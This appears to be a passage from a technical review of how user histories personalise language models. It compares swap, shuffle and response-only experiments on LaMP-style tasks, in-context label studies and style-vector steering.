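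Some evidence for both tasks points the other way. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) used past records to work out how the model's internal activity should change to fit a user, then tested whether the same correction would help with new requests. Corrections from the user's own history transferred better on average than those from random users or from users with matching labels. Removing the average effect of each label didn't eliminate this advantage, so a user's records may contain something beyond a preference for certain tags or categories. However, the paper measured the direction of corrections, so its results don't show what share of accuracy would be lost by substituting another person's records.

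### Swapping the user when choosing between drafts

Other systems use information about the user after the model has written its text. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write 64 drafts for each request, always with the user's own profile in the prompt. A small ranking model then picked the draft it predicted would be closest to what the user actually wrote. The paper compared this ranking model with methods that fit numerical parameters to each user from labelled examples or take such examples as context.

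The swap was tested on XRec, where the task is to explain why a product or place suits a particular person. For every trained method, giving each user another user's fitted parameters or context changed the ROUGE-L of the chosen draft by at most 0.0008. On the Amazon data, the ranking model's choices scored 0.264, while a method that chose almost at random scored 0.196. Swapping users therefore changed the score by at most about 1% of the gap between those two methods.

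Ma and colleagues attribute this to the user's profile having already shaped all 64 drafts, which left little personalisation for the ranking model to do. The swap left that profile in place, so the result doesn't limit how much a history in the prompt could matter. If the ranking model chooses just as well with the wrong user's data, it may have learned mostly what such explanations tend to look like, whoever wrote them.

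### Swapping the user whom a judge has in mind

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) makes the swap in the evaluation instead. It takes 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant and attaches a short profile card to each. The card covers seven traits: the person's feedback style, age, phone price range, level of AI use, role in life, region and schooling. It contains no past inputs or responses, so it is much coarser than a LaMP history.

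Seven assistants answered each request with and without the card. A reward model, trained on users' real choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then compared the answers. When the card was not in its input, the reward model ranked the answer written without the card higher in 62.5% of comparisons. When the user's true card was included, this fell to 54.8%. The answers were the same in both cases, so the 7.7-point drop came entirely from adding the card to the reward model's input.

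Replacing the true card with a scrambled one removed 57% of the shift, or about 4.4 points. The other 3.3 points came from giving the judge any card at all. The share that depended on the true card was 66% for expressive users, who often give both positive and negative feedback, and 34% for silent users, who give almost none. This is plausibly because a card contains more information about how someone judges answers if that person has judged them often. The judge also learned from users' choices, so it may have learned least about people who rarely make any. Hong and colleagues caution against interpreting differences between groups as causal.

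These percentages measure changes in a judge's preferences and are only weak evidence of whether personalisation helped. Even with the true card, the judge preferred the answers written without it slightly more often than not. There is some reason to trust how the judge uses the card, though, because in a separate test against users' real choices, the true card raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%, close to the 82.7% human annotators reached.

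### Why the estimates differ

| Data swapped | What still came from the user | Measure | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records, closely matched | The request, and possibly other records | Probability of the real response | 41% of the gain lost |
| Six past articles, as text, from a similar user | The request | Accuracy in sorting news | 42% of the gain lost |
| User data for ranking drafts | The profile behind all 64 drafts | ROUGE-L of the chosen draft | Change of at most 0.0008 |
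| The judge's profile card | The answers under comparison | The judge's preference | 57% of the shift lost |

Much of the variation comes from what the swap leaves in place. Drafts already shaped by the user's own profile, or other records of hers still in the prompt, can make up for what the swap removes. Romanova and colleagues measured this by replacing the six news articles one at a time. Replacing one or two changed accuracy by at most 0.52 points, whichever kind of replacement they used, evidently because the remaining four or five were enough to show which categories the journalist wrote for. Replacing all six lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with a similar user's articles and by 10.1 with a random user's.

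Log-probability and accuracy, averaged over many requests, can also give quite different shares of lost benefit for the same swap. Suppose a user's history raises the probability of the right category from 60% to 70%, and a matched stranger's history raises it only to 65%. Log-probability reflects the difference, but accuracy stays the same because the right category is the most likely one in all three cases. Now suppose there are only two categories, and the right one has a probability of 45% with no history, 55% with the user's own and 48% with the matched stranger's. Only the user's own history would produce the right answer, so the swap would seem to remove the whole benefit when measured by accuracy.

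Personal habits matter more in some tasks than in others. A news article's category depends largely on its subject, so someone else's articles on the same subjects can replace most of the history. A headline or a product score depends more on the person, but the published gains from the matched swap are pooled across all six LaMP tasks, so they don't show whether headlines and ratings lose more than the rest. They also don't show how much of the surviving 59% came from the user's own remaining records, because that would require replacing the whole history with matched records.

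## Which part of a past record matters: the input, the response or their pairing?

Swapping a whole record replaces both the past input and the past response, so it can't show which of them the model was using. Wu and colleagues took records apart and recombined the pieces. They concluded that past responses account for most of the history's effect and that the correct pairing is often unnecessary, with product ratings as the exception. When Liu and colleagues broke the pairing on a newer model in 2026, more than half of the history's benefit disappeared. The later test may have changed more than the pairing, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict.

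### Nine ways to build a record

Wu and colleagues drew past inputs and past responses from three lists: random records from all users, random records from the user's own history, and the user's own records most similar to the request. They paired inputs from each list with responses from each list, which gave nine combinations. They tested all nine on film tags (LaMP-2), ratings (LaMP-3), headlines (LaMP-4) and paper titles (LaMP-5), using the same small fine-tuned model as in their ownership experiment.

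| | Response: random, anyone's | Response: random, own | Response: closest, own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input: random, anyone's** | Paired | Mismatched | Mismatched |
| **Input: random, own** | Mismatched | Paired | Mismatched |
| **Input: closest, own** | Mismatched | Mismatched | Paired |

Only the diagonal cells keep the pairing, because there both halves come from the same record. In the other six, the model sees a real response next to an input that it did not answer. For the newspaper columnist, such a record could read:

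> "Who Will Teach Our Kids to Swim?" is the title for "The council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Street to cars at weekends, after a summer trial that split shopkeepers and cyclists".

Moving right along a row changes the response from a stranger's to the user's own, then to one from a record close to the request. Moving down a column does the same for the input. If responses matter more, scores should change more along the rows than down the columns.

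The column of strangers' responses controls for format. A past response has the same form as the output the model must produce, so even a stranger's headline shows the model roughly how long a headline is, and a stranger's tag shows that the answer should be a single tag. If the user's own responses work better than strangers' responses, format alone can't be the reason.

In the film-tagging task, only the response comes from the user, because a database supplies the film descriptions. In the other three tasks, both the input and the response are credited to the user, so a difference in authorship can't explain why past responses matter more than past inputs there.

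### Better responses helped more than better inputs

Scores rose with better responses but hardly rose with better inputs. The margins can be very small, though. For headlines, the ROUGE-L scores being compared are 0.155 and 0.153.

Mismatched records sometimes score higher than matched ones. For paper titles, a mismatched combination scored 0.428 and a matched one 0.421. Wu and colleagues took results like this as evidence that the model often doesn't need each response to be paired with its original input.

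For ratings, however, the model did need the pairing. A better score from the user's history helped little when it was attached to the wrong review. If a record pairs "broke after two days, avoid" with five stars, it misrepresents what this reviewer means by five stars. By contrast, a headline above the wrong article still shows how the columnist writes headlines.

The exception is more striking because mismatching often leaves a rating correct. Take an invented reviewer who gives five stars to 70% of products, four stars to 20% and three stars to 10%. If a random score from her history replaces the real one, the chance that the two are equal is

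0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

More than half of the "mismatched" records would then still have the right score. This also happens with film tags, to a lesser extent, if a user relies heavily on a few of them. A mismatched headline or title is almost never the right one. For this reason alone, we would expect mismatching to do the least damage to ratings, yet ratings are where Wu and colleagues found that pairing mattered.

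### What the grid can say about pairing

A mismatched record can beat a matched one even if pairing helps. To see why, suppose that the score s depends on the list the input comes from, the list the response comes from, and a bonus π for correct pairing:

s(I, O) = a_I + b_O + π if I and O come from the same record

s(I, O) = a_I + b_O otherwise

Here a_I is the value of an input from list I, and b_O is the value of a response from list O. R is the list of the user's random records, and C is the list of the user's closest records. A matched random record scores a_R + b_R + π, where π is the value the pairing adds. Replacing its response with one from C, while keeping the input, changes the score to a_R + b_C. The mismatched record scores higher whenever b_C − b_R is larger than π, so it could score higher just because its response is better.

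It would be more informative if a mismatched record outperformed a matched one with the same response. That would mean a_R + b_C exceeded a_C + b_C + π, so the closer input and the correct pairing together added nothing.

One can get a better estimate of the pairing bonus by combining the four cells that contain only the user's own material:

π ≈ ½ [s(R, R) + s(C, C) − s(R, C) − s(C, R)]

Each input list and each response list appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their values cancel and only the pairing bonus remains. This works only if the input and response values are additive. They may not be, since a response about sensor networks could be worth more next to an input on the same topic, even if the two come from different papers. The estimate would count that extra value as a pairing effect.

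In the grid, every move from a matched cell to a mismatched one changes an input or a response as well as the pairing. Changing only the pairing would require shuffling the responses among two or more of one user's records, so that the intact and shuffled prompts contain the same inputs and the same responses.

The mismatch may also be fairly mild for specialists. If the computer scientist's title "Let Sleeping Nodes Lie" is wrongly paired with her abstract on locating lost sensors, both still concern sensor networks. A model could infer her field and title style from that record about as well as from the correct one. The result for paper titles is therefore weak evidence about mismatches between unrelated subjects.

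Breaking the pairs could also hardly have done much harm on that task, because a correctly paired record did no better than no record. When Salemi and colleagues ran the same model on the same validation data without any history, it scored 0.424, compared with 0.421 with the matched record and 0.428 with the mismatched one.

### Leaving out half of the record

Wu and colleagues also gave the model only the inputs or only the responses from a user's records. They kept the wording close to that of the standard prompts:

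| Task | Full record | Input only | Response only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags | "The tag for the movie: [Input] is [Output]" | "The previous movies are [Input]" | "The tag for the previous movies are [Output]" |
| Ratings | "[Output] is the score for [Input]" | "The previous reviews are [Input]" | "[Output] are the score for the previous review" |
| Headlines | "[Output] is the title for [Input]" | "The previous articles are [Input]" | "[Output] are the title for previous articles" |
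| Paper titles | "[Output] is the title for [Input]" | "The previous papers are [Input]" | "[Output] are the title for the previous papers" |

For the columnist, the response-only prompt would be:

> "Who Gets Mill Street on a Saturday?", "Who Will Teach Our Kids to Swim?" are the title for previous articles. Generate a headline for the following article: The transit agency will end late-night buses on six routes in January, because too few passengers ride after eleven to cover the drivers' wages.

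Response-only prompts did as well as full records or better on film tags, headlines and paper titles. Input-only prompts did worse on all four tasks. Ratings were again the exception, with full records beating scores on their own. (That advantage depends on how much fits in the prompt, because full rating records did badly once there were too many of them.)

This is better evidence against the need for pairing than the grid is, because a response-only prompt contains no pairing, whereas a mismatched record contains a false one that could mislead the model. If full records don't do better than response-only prompts, including the article that each headline belonged to evidently helps the model little.

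When a model predicts a reviewer's rating from the text of her new review, a history of only her scores, such as "5, 4, 5 are the score for the previous review", indicates that she is fairly generous. It doesn't indicate whether she means three stars or five when she writes "does the job". Past reviews paired with their scores could help the model interpret her wording.

A user's past tags show which of the 15 film tags they tend to choose, and that may be most of what the model can use from their history, even though it has to choose a tag for a particular film. The response-only test doesn't by itself rule out that any user's tags would have helped. Giving the model a stranger's tags in the same format would check this.

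A headline or title contains some of the information in its input. "Who Gets Mill Street on a Saturday?" includes the street's name and suggests the dispute, and a paper's title usually gives its subject. A response-only prompt made of headlines or titles therefore still contains a short, partial version of each input. A tag or a star rating contains much less of its input. Of the three tasks on which response-only prompts held up, film tagging separates input from response most cleanly.

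The model's training may also have favoured response-only prompts. A fine-tuned model has already learned from thousands of examples what a headline or a score should look like and how to derive one from an article or a review, so it needs worked examples in the prompt less than a frozen model does. It still lacks information about the user, and a list of that user's past responses may supply enough of it.

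### Past inputs may have chosen the past responses

Past inputs can still affect the output after they are deleted from the prompt. If the retriever chose the records by comparing the current article with past articles, those past articles influenced which headlines the prompt contains.

How much this matters depends on which fields the retriever searches. Salemi and colleagues use the current input as the query, but they don't specify in their description of the method whether the retriever compares it with past inputs, past responses or both. Wu and colleagues built on the same benchmark and ranked records by BM25 in at least some experiments.

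Suppose the retriever picks the story about closing Mill Street because it and the transit article both discuss cuts and councils. A response-only prompt then includes the headline, "Who Gets Mill Street on a Saturday?", but not the story. That headline shares almost no words with the transit article, so a retriever that searched only headlines might have chosen a different one. The experiment would show that the model doesn't need the past article in its prompt, but the system would still need the article for retrieval.

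The grid's third column has the same problem. A "closest" response comes from a record that resembles the request, and the past input may have helped establish that resemblance. Replacing random responses with the closest ones therefore supplies better responses, but the input may have helped select them. Comparing strangers' random responses with the user's own random responses avoids this problem because no retriever is involved.

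Earlier results with whole records suggest that the difference is important for headlines. On Salemi and colleagues' test set, the fine-tuned Flan-T5-base had these ROUGE-L scores with a single record:

| Record in the prompt | Headlines, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.140 |
| Random, anyone's | 0.147 |
| Random, own | 0.148 |
| Closest own, by BM25 | 0.153 |
| Closest own, by Contriever | 0.159 |

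Replacing a stranger's random record with a random one from the user's own history raised the score by only 0.001. Choosing the user's record with a retriever added another 0.005 or 0.011. So most of the advantage of a good headline record over a random one comes from the choice of record, where past inputs could still matter. These scores are for full records, so they don't show how much a better response would contribute by itself.

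Film tagging depends less on retrieval. Scores were several points higher even with a random record from the user's own history than with a random record from a stranger's, which makes film tagging the best task for testing whether responses help without any guidance from inputs.

The distinction would matter to a company that wanted to save storage or keep less private text. Results from response-only prompts suggest that it could send the model a list of old headlines without the articles. To justify deleting the articles, it would have to show that choosing headlines by searching past headlines works as well as choosing them by searching past articles, with only headlines in the prompt in both cases.

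### Is a difference of 0.002 real?

Wu and colleagues do not mention repeated runs when describing their training setup, so it is unclear how much their scores would change if they trained the same model again. This makes a gap as small as the one between 0.155 and 0.153 especially hard to interpret.

In the headline scores above, replacing BM25 with Contriever changes ROUGE-L by 0.006, three times the gap, and the whole range from no history to the best single record is 0.019. Salemi and colleagues don't give error bars for these scores either.

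A rough calculation also suggests caution. Suppose ROUGE-L scores for individual headlines have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the experiment covers 1,500 headlines. The average then has a standard error of

0.15 / √1,500 ≈ 0.004

Two prompts tested on the same headlines would share some of that error, so the error in their difference would be smaller. But it would probably still be about as large as the 0.002 gap, even before counting any variation between training runs.

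The gap of 0.007 for paper titles is larger, but the same doubt applies. Input-only prompts, by contrast, did worse on all four tasks, which used different kinds of data and different metrics. Chance could easily produce one small gap in ROUGE, but it is less likely to produce four gaps in the same direction. The claim that past responses are more useful than past inputs therefore has better support than the claim that pairing doesn't matter.

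### Shuffling responses on a frozen model

Liu and colleagues tested pairing directly in the same set of experiments as their matched swap. Their "action shuffle" ("action" is their term for a past response) breaks the link between each past input and the user's response to it. They again measured the gain in log-probability over no history.

| History given to the frozen Qwen3.5-9B | Pairing | Gain per token | Quality index |
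|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own records | Intact | +0.041 | 100.0 |
| Matched record from another user | Intact | +0.024 | 99.1 |
| Shuffled responses | Broken | +0.018 | 98.7 |
| Random record from another user | Intact | +0.012 | 98.5 |

Shuffling the responses cut the gain by 0.023, or 56%. In the earlier example of a 12-token headline, the user's own records made the real headline about 1.64 times as probable. With shuffled responses, they made it about 1.24 times as probable (e^(12 × 0.018)).

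The shuffle hurt performance more than replacing a record with a matched one from another person did. A stranger's correctly paired record seems to have been more useful to this model than the user's own inputs and responses paired wrongly. If responses accounted for nearly all of the benefit and pairing hardly mattered, the shuffle should have had very little effect.

The average may understate the effect on some tasks because it covers all six public LaMP tasks, including tweets, where the records have no past inputs to mispair. If the six tasks count equally and the shuffle had no effect on tweets, the average loss on the other five would be 0.023 × 6/5, or about 0.028.

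How far this contradicts Wu and colleagues depends on where the shuffled responses came from, which is unclear from the description of the test.

The shuffled responses may have come from the user's other records. In that case, everything in the prompt is still the user's own, and the whole loss of 0.023 comes from broken pairing. The test would then probably understate the value of pairing, because the histories were short. They averaged 512 tokens, and three retrieved records take up about 560, so a typical prompt had roughly three records. Randomly shuffling responses among three records leaves each record with its own response a third of the time, and a history of one record can't be shuffled this way.

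Or the responses may have come from other people's matched records, so that the prompt combined the user's past inputs with strangers' responses. The shuffle would then remove both the user's responses and the pairing. A matched record from another user also lacks the user's response but keeps its pairing, and its gain is 0.024. If it made no difference whose input was in the prompt, the further drop to 0.018 would come from breaking the pair. Pairing would then account for only 0.006 of the original 0.041 gain, about 15%, while the user's own response would account for 0.017. That would fit Wu and colleagues' conclusion quite well.

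The matching variables (content, relevance, length and date) favour the second possibility. Their average difference from the original records is 0.002 standard deviations for the user's own records, 0.039 for the shuffle and 0.041 for the matched swap. If the shuffle had only rearranged responses among the same records, the past inputs and dates would have stayed the same, and its figure should have been close to 0.002. Instead it is close to the figure for the matched swap, which suggests that the shuffle brought in material from other, closely matched records. But these could also have been other records by the same user, and if the measure of length includes the response, rearranging responses could explain part of the difference.

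The size of the effect is also uncertain. The results include no confidence intervals for the gains, and another column, which appears to list the change from the user's own records directly, gives the loss from shuffling as 0.025 instead of 0.023. This 0.002 difference is small compared with the total loss, but it matters more for the 0.006 gap between the shuffle and the matched swap. That gap is too small to show reliably whether breaking the pairing is worse than losing the user's own record.

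### Why the studies could disagree

Even if the shuffle used only the user's own responses, the two findings could both be right, because the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Mix-and-match grid | Shuffled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Flan-T5-base, fine-tuned on the task | Qwen3.5-9B, frozen |
| Tasks | Film tags, ratings, headlines and titles, reported separately | All six public tasks, averaged |
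| Test data | Users who were not in the training data | Later items by users with earlier records |
| Records | Random or closest to the request | Chosen by a trained controller |
| Measure | Accuracy, rating error or ROUGE | Probability of the user's real response |

Fine-tuning may be the most important difference. A model fine-tuned on mismatched records and tested on more of them can learn to ignore the articles and use only the headlines. Mismatching would then do little harm, even if correct pairs would have been informative. A frozen model has had no such training, so it may treat a mismatched headline as the columnist's genuine response to the article paired with it.

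The reverse is possible if a model is trained only on correct pairs and then tested on mismatched ones. The unfamiliar prompts could lower its score for reasons unrelated to the user. To interpret a fine-tuned model's drop in score on mismatched pairs, readers need to know which prompts it was trained on.

The choice of records probably made the shuffle look more harmful. Liu and colleagues trained their controller on intact records to select those that raised the probability of the real response, so it would tend to favour records whose pairing was useful. Wu and colleagues chose records at random or by similarity, without checking whether the pairing helped.

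Pooling the tasks hides the one difference Wu and colleagues found between them. If shuffling the scores greatly reduces performance on ratings and shuffling headlines has almost no effect, the average could still show a sizeable loss. The pool also includes citations, where it is hard to tell what pairing contributes because a past abstract and its title both mainly indicate what the author works on. Separate results for each task would show whether the shuffling test confirms that ratings are an exception or contradicts the finding on headlines and titles.

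The measures also differ in sensitivity, since a shuffle could lower the log-probability of the real headline without changing ROUGE. The quality index, based on the ordinary metrics, did fall by 1.3 points with the shuffle, so the effect was not confined to probabilities, although the index is an average over six tasks.

In a separate stress test, Liu and colleagues found that a bad past response can worsen a frozen model's output even when the past input is relevant. Adding an irrelevant record to the pool from which the controller chose lowered the quality index by only 0.1 points, from 99.3 to 99.2. Adding a record that was relevant to the request but conflicted with the user's usual behaviour lowered it by a further 0.7 points, to 98.5. The share of requests on which the history made the output worse than no history rose from 13.1% to 19.0%.

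The average number of records chosen rose only from 1.08 to 1.25, so the conflicting record probably entered a minority of the prompts. When it did, it may have been selected because its input resembled the request, and its response then misled the model. This supports the view that responses strongly influence the output. It may also explain why shuffling could harm a frozen model so much, since shuffling also puts a misleading response next to an input that looks relevant.

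A response-only prompt would separate the two explanations, because it removes the pairing without adding a false one. If the frozen model did as well with responses alone as with full records, the shuffle would have hurt performance by creating misleading pairs, and Wu and colleagues' conclusion would hold for this model too. If it did much worse, the correct pairs would be useful. Liu and colleagues mention context-only and action-only checks, which correspond to input-only and response-only prompts, but report no results for either.

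## Why might past responses carry more information than past inputs?

Wu and colleagues found that past responses helped their model more than past inputs did, often even when the inputs were missing or mismatched. A response may reveal more about the user than an input does, or it may just show the model what a valid answer looks like. It may also carry the user's style. Or perhaps the model benefits from anything the user wrote, whether it was an input or a response. These explanations make different predictions about whether responses need to be paired with their inputs, whether other people's records would help, and whether a history helps when the user wrote only the inputs.

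### Updating a belief about the user

Imagine that every user belongs to some type t, which determines how likely they are to give each response to a given input. An ideal reader starts with a probability p(t) for each type, reads the history P and updates:

p(t | P) ∝ p(t) ∏ p(y_i | x_i, t)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and ∏ means that the reader multiplies the terms for all the records. A type becomes more believable if users of that type would probably have responded as this user did. To predict the response y to a new input x, the reader averages over the types:

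p(y | x, P) = Σ_t p(y | x, t) p(t | P)

This is Bayesian inference. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of the same form to describe how language models learn from any examples in a prompt. Instead of a user type, that equation has a more general hypothesis, which can cover the task, the kind of input to expect and the format of the answer.

The first formula is biased toward responses because it takes the past inputs as given, leaving out p(x_i | t), the probability that a user of type t would have had that input. This is reasonable for a columnist whose editor hands out articles without regard to who will write the headline, but wrong for the computer scientist, who chose to work on sensor networks and wrote the abstracts herself. In her case each record should contribute p(x_i | t) · p(y_i | x_i, t), and the abstracts alone would reveal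 a good deal about her. So the formula can't prove that responses are more informative, and is more useful for working out when responses would be enough by themselves.

### A columnist and a film reviewer

Suppose there are two equally common types of columnist. One writes question headlines 80% of the time and the other 20%, whatever the article. If a history contains three question headlines, the probability that the columnist belongs to the first type is

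0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 98.5%

The chance that her next headline is a question rises from 50% to about 79% (0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2). This calculation doesn't use the articles, so deleting them or attaching the wrong ones wouldn't change the result.

Now suppose there are two equally common types of film reviewer, and both review horror films and comedies in equal numbers. One type gives every horror film five stars and every comedy two. The other does the opposite. Both give five stars half the time, so a list of scores such as "5, 2, 5" is equally likely from either, and a reader who sees it should still give each type a 50% chance. A list of the films doesn't help either, because both types review the same mixture. But a single film correctly paired with its score, such as a horror film with five stars, is enough to identify the reviewer's type.

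| Probability of the right type, given | Responses alone | Inputs alone | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three question headlines | 98.5% | 50% | 98.5% |
| One horror film with five stars | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Information theory has a way of splitting up what a record reveals about the type:

I(t; x, y) = I(t; y) + I(t; x | y)

The first term on the right is the information the response gives by itself, and the second is what the input adds once the reader knows the response. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely types. A record from the columnist carries 0.28 bits, all from the response, while a record from the reviewer carries 1 bit, all added by the input.

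Pairing the reviewer's scores with the wrong films is worse than showing the scores alone. If she gave a horror film five stars and a comedy two, swapping the scores makes the reader certain of the wrong type, while the scores alone would have left the reader at 50%. The frozen model in the shuffling test by Liu and colleagues may have been misled in the same way.

Real histories combine the two cases. A reviewer's scores alone could show that she is harsh, but if she is also more generous to horror, only seeing each score paired with its input would show that. The inference view is therefore consistent with the finding that pairing mattered for ratings but not much for headlines, titles or film tags. However, the calculation only shows what an ideal reader could learn, and a language model may learn less or learn something else.

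### Responses as examples of a valid answer

According to the format account, past responses help because they show the model how long an answer should be, how to lay it out and which options are available. The benefit would then not come from personalisation, since anyone's responses would work.

The best-known evidence comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They worked with six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and usually put 16 labelled examples in the prompt. The tasks were classification and multiple choice, such as deciding whether a text was positive or whether one sentence paraphrased another. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set cost only 0 to 5 points. Other changes did more harm:

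| Change to the examples | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the right set | Loss of 0 to 5 points |
| Sentences from an unrelated source in place of the inputs | Loss of 3 to 16 points in most set-ups |
| Random English words in place of the labels | Loss of 5 to 16 points when the model predicts the label from the text |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

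Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model what kind of text to expect, what the possible answers are and how to format them. The model could already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, so it could do without correct labels.

This reasoning doesn't fully apply to a user's history. A model may well have learned in training what a five-star review usually sounds like, but it can't have learned that one private reviewer gives five stars only to horror. Wu and colleagues also found that pairing mattered most for ratings, whereas the format account, if anything, predicts that it should matter least there, because the link between a review's tone and its score is common knowledge.

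The two studies also differ on responses without inputs. Labels alone were useless to the models Min and colleagues tested, but past responses alone worked as well as full records on three of the four tasks in Wu and colleagues' study. Flan-T5 had already learned the format in fine-tuning, so the past responses must have helped in some other way.

One part of the 2022 study does support the format account. Min and colleagues tested MetaICL, a model trained to learn from examples in the prompt, and random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. They suggest that this kind of training makes a model more likely to rely on simple features such as layout and to ignore how inputs relate to labels, which is harder to learn. Fine-tuning may have had the same effect on Flan-T5.

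Min and colleagues noted limits to their result. On one set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered a model's score by nearly 14 points. They also left open whether the finding extends to writing tasks, where it is hard to supply a wrong answer that still looks typical. That open question applies to headlines and paper titles, since both are writing tasks.

### What later models do with the labels

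Random labels cancel each other out, so a model can ignore them. Flipped labels are a harder test because they consistently teach the wrong answer. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that large models could follow flipped labels, while small ones kept relying on what they had learned in training. GPT-3's accuracy fell to chance but no lower. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reported that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, weakened the ability to follow flipped labels, and that training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it.

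The labels in a prompt's examples affect current small models' answers, but these models can't fully adopt a mapping that contradicts their training. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B eight examples of film-review sentiment. It scored 92.5% when the labels were right and 47.4% when they were flipped, and it followed the flipped labels in about half of its answers. Over eight tasks, flipping the labels lowered its average score from 79.3% to 52.8%, below the 69.5% it scored with no examples.

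*In-Context Fixation* (Ming Liu, 2026) reproduced the random-label result on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but also found a setting in which the labels strongly affected accuracy. The task was to label short descriptions as "dog" or "cat". With a balanced mix of labels in the examples, the models got 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions right. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", they got 12% or less. When Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

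The models seem to treat the labels in the prompt as the set of permitted answers. If nearly all of a user's past film tags are "comedy" and "romance", the model may simply choose one of those two. This would make the format account and the inference account harder to tell apart. It is a format effect because any list of tags would restrict the model in the same way, but the restriction is also personal because the tags are the user's own. This explanation would fit the news-sorting result of Romanova and colleagues, in which six category labels without their articles reproduced most of the gap between the user's own history and a random stranger's.

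Liu's argument that the nonsense-word result is inconsistent with Bayesian accounts seems weak. Liu reasons that such varied nonsense should have given the model no information, but a reader who has seen eight nonsense words in the answer position has good reason to expect a ninth. Krishna Kumar cites more direct evidence against these accounts, from studies which found that models break consistency rules that true Bayesian inference would obey. So it is safer to use the formula to work out what a history contains than to describe how a model reads it.

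*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on labels. It tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on classifying political texts, with the most similar labelled examples in the prompt. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, these examples raised the F1 of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 0.548 to 0.774. On the two tasks where retrieval helped substantially, picking the most common label among the retrieved examples, without using a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the gain. When a pair of labels was swapped and the retrieved texts were left unchanged, the model's predictions moved towards the new labels.

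The vote used past inputs only to choose which labels to retrieve, and the response-only prompts of Wu and colleagues may have used them the same way. The effect of swapping labels also suggests that the 2022 random-label result arose partly because the tasks were easy. The political texts, by contrast, had up to 49 categories, and no model could guess the coding scheme from general knowledge.

In two studies of tasks with unfamiliar rules, models relied on the examples being correct. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained models on image puzzles whose rule appears only in the examples, never in words. Shuffling the answers or the images among the examples lowered the trained models' scores by 33 to 52 points, and the untrained model's score by much less. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) used text tasks that a model can solve only from the examples,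 and found that corrupted examples made it more likely to follow the wrong rule. So training can make a model rely either more or less on correct input-answer pairs, depending on whether the training tasks can be solved without them.

Inputs in the prompt also affect the output. Qiu and colleagues put 32 film-review sentences with sentiment labels in the prompt and edited some of them, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" and updating the label to match. Every example was still correct, but accuracy fell, and for some models it fell below the accuracy with no examples. Smaller models lost more accuracy. The edited inputs had presumably taught the models to expect negation where there was none. Similarly, a columnist's old articles could lead a model to write a worse headline for a new article if they were very unlike it, even if each old article was paired with its correct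 headline.

### Isolating the user's style

A third possibility is that responses matter because they carry the user's style, while inputs carry mostly content. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, built a method called StyleVector on this idea. For each past input x_i, they had GPT-3.5 write a neutral response ŷ_i, with no knowledge of the user. They then ran Llama-2-7B on the input followed by the user's real response, and again on the same input followed by the neutral one. Each time they recorded h, the list of numbers in one of the model's internal layers at the last token. The average difference is the user's style vector:

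s_u = (1/n) Σ [h(x_i, y_i) − h(x_i, ŷ_i)]

Both sides of the comparison contain the same input, so most of its content should cancel out, leaving whatever distinguishes the user's response from a generic writer's. The method personalises a new text by adding a multiple of s_u to the same layer at each token the model generates, with none of the user's history in the prompt.

| Task (ROUGE-L) | No history | Two retrieved records | Style vector |
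|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Paper titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.283 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.145 |

The vector did better than retrieved records on all of these tasks, but Llama 2's scores without any history are suspiciously low. Flan-T5-base scored 0.140 on headlines without history, over three times Llama 2's score here. When asked for a headline about keeping teenagers safe online, Llama 2 produced "Set boundaries and rules for internet use", which is advice. Some of the gain may come from pushing the model towards text that looks like a headline or title, regardless of who wrote it.

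A related problem is that the user's responses came from a person and the neutral ones came from GPT-3.5, so the vector also points from machine prose to human prose. Steering with another user's vector would show how much of the effect is personal. One of the paper's demonstrations does suggest that the vector captures specific habits. When Zhang, Liu and their co-authors had GPT rewrite a user's past headlines in an exclamatory style and recomputed the vector, the model's new headline ended in an exclamation mark.

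The same user's history shows how retrieval by topic can miss style. For the article on teenagers, Contriever ranked "Internet Predators: Parents, Monitor Your Children!" first among the past headlines. The headline closest to the style vector was "The Anxiety of Hiring a Nanny: Tips for the Screening Process", which Contriever ranked sixteenth. The article's real headline was "Social Media Gone Awry: Tips for Teens to Stay Safe", which also has "Tips for" after a colon. In this single hand-picked case, the nanny headline is useful almost entirely for its form rather than its subject.

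Longer texts give a model more evidence of a user's style. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) had current models describe a user's style under 28 headings from four past texts, then checked the description against a text the model had not seen. For one author of abstracts, the description correctly predicted the order of the argument and the phrase "In this paper", and it put the average sentence length at 24 words (the actual figure was 25.5). For one reviewer, it predicted a sign-off word for word. Past responses evidently contain stable personal habits that a model can find.

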